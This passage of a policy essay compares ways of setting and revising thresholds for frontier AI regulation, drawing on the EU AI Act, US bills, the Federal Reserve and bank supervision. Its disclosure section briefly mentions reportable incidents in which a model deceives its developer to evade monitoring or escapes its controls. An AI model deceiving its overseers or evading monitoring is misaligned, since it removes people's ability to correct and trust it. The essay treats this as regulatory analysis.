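| Test every model | 200 | 9 | 19 |
| Test only models above the threshold | 80 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
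| Also test ten smaller models that officials pick, one of them dangerous | 90 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The threshold avoids 120 tests and about 12 false alarms, but it lets through almost two additional dangerous models. That trade is worthwhile if the tests are expensive, but not if a single missed model could cause a catastrophe. The last row shows that officials can recover some of the loss at little cost if they know which models to test.

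The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, has this structure. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework stating which abilities they would treat as a possible catastrophic risk. These developers would therefore write their own capability triggers, which could be vague. To limit this, the bill would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. A developer that made a significant change to its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification.

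### Europe's presumption

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption, one that holds until somebody disproves it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply.

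The right to contest protects harmless models when the threshold turns out to be too low. Developers far behind the frontier can also argue that their models are less capable than the best ones, since the Act makes that comparison. That would address part of David Sacks's complaint about the 10^25 threshold, although a start-up would still have to pay for lawyers and tests. It is also difficult to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and Anthropic couldn't do so for its own model in May 2025.

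The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which puts it under the same duties. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a large impact on the market. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

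Designation protects against dangerous small models only if officials notice them. Officials will easily notice a popular chatbot, but they could miss a small model trained on genetic data, which might have few users and no published test results.

The Commission can change the threshold or supplement it with benchmarks without a new law. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. The Commission gained this power in August 2024 and had not used it to change the threshold by September 2026.

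### Reviews and expiry dates

California's law relies on scheduled review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can check. These criteria favour compute thresholds over capability tests. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature votes to change it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

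The July FRONTIER text would let the Under Secretary change the thresholds directly, after a review at least every two years. However, she could only raise them, so she could correct for covering too many models but not too few. The bill would require her to cover the developers whose activities pose a catastrophic risk and to take account of improvements in efficiency. Those improvements let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but she could not do so.

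In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), the policy scholars Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener call this approach planned adaptive regulation. Lawmakers expect to learn more, so they include in the rule a procedure for gathering evidence and revising it. The revision can be discretionary, where officials look at the evidence and decide, or automatic, where a formula changes the rule when some measurement changes. They also consider the drawbacks of revising, such as the expense of the reviews and the instability for people who have to plan around the rule, so more frequent revision isn't always better.

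Planned reviews often happen late. Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set a new ozone standard in 1979 and finished its next reviews in 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020. The schedule called for eight reviews in those 41 years, and the agency finished some of the five only because a court set a deadline. A late ozone review only delays the use of new research, because the same dose of ozone does the same damage to a lung in any year, but a compute threshold gets less accurate every year that nobody reviews it.

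An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers because the rule ends unless they renew it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal to override state AI laws for three years. If the override turned out to be a mistake, opponents would only have to block its renewal. Emergency orders against a dangerous model would also expire under the FRONTIER bill. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding.

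An expiry date guards against a rule outliving its purpose, but it can also end a rule that nobody has found anything wrong with. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists. The Senate didn't vote in time, and the programme lapsed. Expiry dates are therefore safer for restrictions that would do a lot of harm if kept by mistake, such as a halt to a company's work, than for a duty to report incidents.

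### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, once replaced dates with an observed condition, much as supporters of capability triggers recommend. In August 2011 it announced that it expected to keep interest rates near zero until at least mid-2013. In January 2012 it moved the date to late 2014, and that September to mid-2015. In December 2012 it dropped the date and said rates would stay near zero at least as long as unemployment, then 7.7%, was above 6.5%. This applied provided that the bank forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and people's long-term expectations of inflation stayed stable.

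Most of the bank's policymakers expected unemployment of between 7.4% and 7.7% at the end of 2013 and at least 6.8% a year later. It fell to 6.7% by December 2013 and below 6.5% in April 2014. Unlike a date, a condition tied to unemployment could adjust to this mistake.

But the unemployment rate had become a worse guide to the economy, because it had fallen partly as people stopped looking for work. Inflation was also still below the bank's 2% target. In December 2013 the bank said it would probably keep rates near zero "well past the time" that unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, it dropped the 6.5% threshold and promised to consider a wide range of information instead. It first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

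The bank had always described 6.5% as a point at which it would start to consider raising rates, so dropping the number did not break a promise, and it was probably the right decision given how low inflation was. But the people who had chosen the number removed it after only 15 months, just before it would have mattered. A capability trigger has the same two weaknesses. A test score can rise for reasons that have little to do with danger, and a developer or regulator who is free to revise the trigger will be most tempted to do so when a model is about to reach it.

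### Thresholds on the company

A rule can also apply to companies above a certain size, whichever models they train. The July FRONTIER text combines company size with a compute threshold. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. It must have a safety framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and must hire a licensed evaluator to assess its safety continuously. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said this would cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

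Spending is in some ways a better measure than training compute because it includes money for better data, failed experiments and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't avoid a spending threshold by moving its effort from one stage of training to another. The threshold also protects against errors in forecasting the price of chips. If computation gets cheaper, a start-up that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model for a few million dollars still won't count as large.

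The July bill's revenue test does not protect against error in the forecast that only rich companies can build dangerous models, and that forecast will eventually be wrong if efficiency keeps improving. The test also leaves the same gap as the revenue tests in state law, since a laboratory with no sales does not count as large however much it spends. The gap was wider in an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which required $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the July bill, a laboratory with no sales would at least have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents.

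Bank regulators have used company size in this way for much longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015 Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed little risk. Congress raised it to $250 billion in May 2018, when Silicon Valley Bank had a little over $50 billion. It also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to any bank with more than $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose fairly light requirements for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

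Silicon Valley Bank then grew to about $212 billion in assets by the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The higher threshold was only part of the cause. The Federal Reserve found in its review that its supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but had been too slow to make it fix them. It also estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and 17% short by February. Those shortfalls would have been a warning, but the stress test that the Federal Reserve gave large banks in 2022 used a scenario with falling interest rates, so it might not have revealed a weakness to rising ones.

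The Federal Reserve could have applied stricter rules to banks below the new threshold, much as the European Commission can designate a smaller AI model, but it largely chose not to. Automatic revision might have worked better. If Congress had tied the original $50 billion threshold to the size of the US economy, it would have risen to about $70 billion by 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which had $116 billion in assets at the end of 2020, would have come back under the stricter rules that year.

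### Disclosure and incident reports

Disclosure duties are useful whichever dangers appear, and they give officials the evidence to revise the other rules. Deciding what developers must report is difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws tie several kinds of reportable incident to actual harm, such as death or injury, while the Great American AI Act did not. The July FRONTIER text also covers incidents without harm, including stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that substantially raises the risk.

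Near misses matter because catastrophes are too rare to learn from. Aviation regulators have collected confidential reports of them since 1976, and pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million. A regulator would learn much more about whether a rule was working from fifty incidents in which a model escaped its controls but did no damage than from a few years without a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems partly because agencies may find they can deal with some of the harms under existing laws.

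A rise in reports, though, may mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that developers have got better at noticing problems. Developers who monitor their models carefully will also report more than those who don't. A rule that tightened automatically with the number of reports would punish careful developers, so a regulator should use the reports to decide what to investigate.

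Some proposals rely on measurements instead of incidents. Representative Whitesides' Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, track how much AI systems contribute to developing their successors. Whitesides' office says evaluators could request developers' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI does without human review. These figures would help settle disputes such as whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for faster research.

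In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that transparency would not be enough unless Congress also made safety standards mandatory. This is a fair objection to stopping at disclosure, but a government with two years of incident reports will be able to write much better standards than one with none.

### What brings the federal duties into force

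Three frontier AI bills are before Congress, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None had become law by December 4, 2026. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

The table draws on the July text for the FRONTIER Act. For the other proposals, it draws on Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*, and Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

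| Proposal | What starts the main duties | When government may block a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training compute above 10^26, with more duties as revenue and spending rise | The Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk | July version in committee; revised version published |
| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | Release needs approval | Announced December 3 |
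| SAFE AI Act | A plan to use a frontier model internally or release it | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | For evaluators, finding an imminent risk, which they must report within 72 hours | A court agrees that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; Anthropic is rewriting part of it |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the original FRONTIER Act to committee on July 23. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original. The original would have overridden parts of the state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision would not override stronger state laws, and neither would the MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts.

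Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER text both allow the government to block a model only when the risk is imminent. This requires a harder forecast than a capability trigger does, even though it seems to suit people who distrust forecasts. A test can show whether a model can help with a cyberattack. To show that a catastrophe is imminent, an official also has to predict who will get access to the model, what they will try to do, and whether their targets can defend themselves. The predicted harm must also include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A government with the evidence that led Anthropic to add safeguards in May 2025 probably could not have proved that a disaster was imminent.

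The two texts differ in how quickly the government can act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, and the developer could then demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Requiring a court's agreement protects developers from officials who want to punish them, a danger that Londono and others consider real. A short-term order that a court can quickly review would protect them almost as well, with much less delay.

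The July FRONTIER text would also require licensed evaluators to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that the expected benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Forecasters have almost no track record of estimating the probability of such catastrophes, so two competent evaluators could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the burden of proof by requiring approval before release (Targeted News Service, December 3). The government would not have to predict which releases were urgent threats, because every model the law covers would need approval. Hashim and colleagues report that independent organisations, not the government, would do the testing. Tests that were too cautious would also delay harmless models.

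The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of these rules. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use, which would close the gap left by rules that apply only at release. CAISI could also make developers limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Researchers can measure the growth of time horizons more reliably than their level, which gives a growth limit one advantage over a fixed capability threshold. But a growth limit would need frequent testing, and someone would still have to decide what rate was safe.

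The bill's sponsors call it a minimum standard that states can exceed and say it is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for time horizons to grow about 32-fold at the latest pace. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government would depend on the part of the law that requires the most urgent judgments. The executive branch is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

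### Predictability and lobbying

The main objection to all these designs is that companies can't plan around a rule that can be revised. A company may spend a year preparing a training run and then find that the threshold has moved. Revision also gives companies a reason to lobby whoever controls it, such as an under secretary who can exempt a company by changing one number.

But lawmakers can limit revision in advance by specifying who may change the threshold, how often, by how much and on what evidence. Under the July FRONTIER text, a change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. A developer starting a five-month training run would therefore know the threshold for the whole run. The Under Secretary would also have to publish the reasons for each decision, including a decision to change nothing.

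A limit on the size of each change would help developers plan further ahead. Suppose an official can raise or lower a threshold of 10^26 by no more than a factor of two each year. A developer planning a model two years ahead would know the threshold will be between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26. That range is wide, but the largest developers would be above it and most start-ups below it. However, a threshold limited in this way can't keep up with sudden change. If efficiency improved tenfold in a year, the threshold would take more than three years to catch up.

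Companies also lobby against fixed rules. The statute that set the $50 billion threshold for banks had no procedure for revising it, and the banks lobbied Congress until it changed. The threshold rose fivefold at once because nobody had planned for smaller adjustments. Small, regular adjustments give companies less to win each time. A power that can only raise a threshold, like the one in the July FRONTIER text, gives them more to win, because lowering the threshold again would require a new law.

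A formula for updating a threshold removes most of the opportunity for lobbying, and it works even when officials do nothing. Since 1972 US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Half a century later the threshold was still $10,000, though prices had risen more than sevenfold, and banks were filing about 20 million reports a year. Linking the threshold to inflation would have prevented its real value from falling.

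No equally good index exists for AI. The price of computation is fairly easy to measure, and a formula could use it to keep the burden on small firms steady. But estimates of how fast developers are becoming more efficient range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, and if a formula used them, the lobbying would only shift to which estimate to choose. A formula also can't add a danger that nobody had thought of when it was written. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as the number, which can't be done automatically. Lawmakers could leave routine changes to a formula and require a slower, public procedure, with a vote or a veto, for changing what the rule measures.
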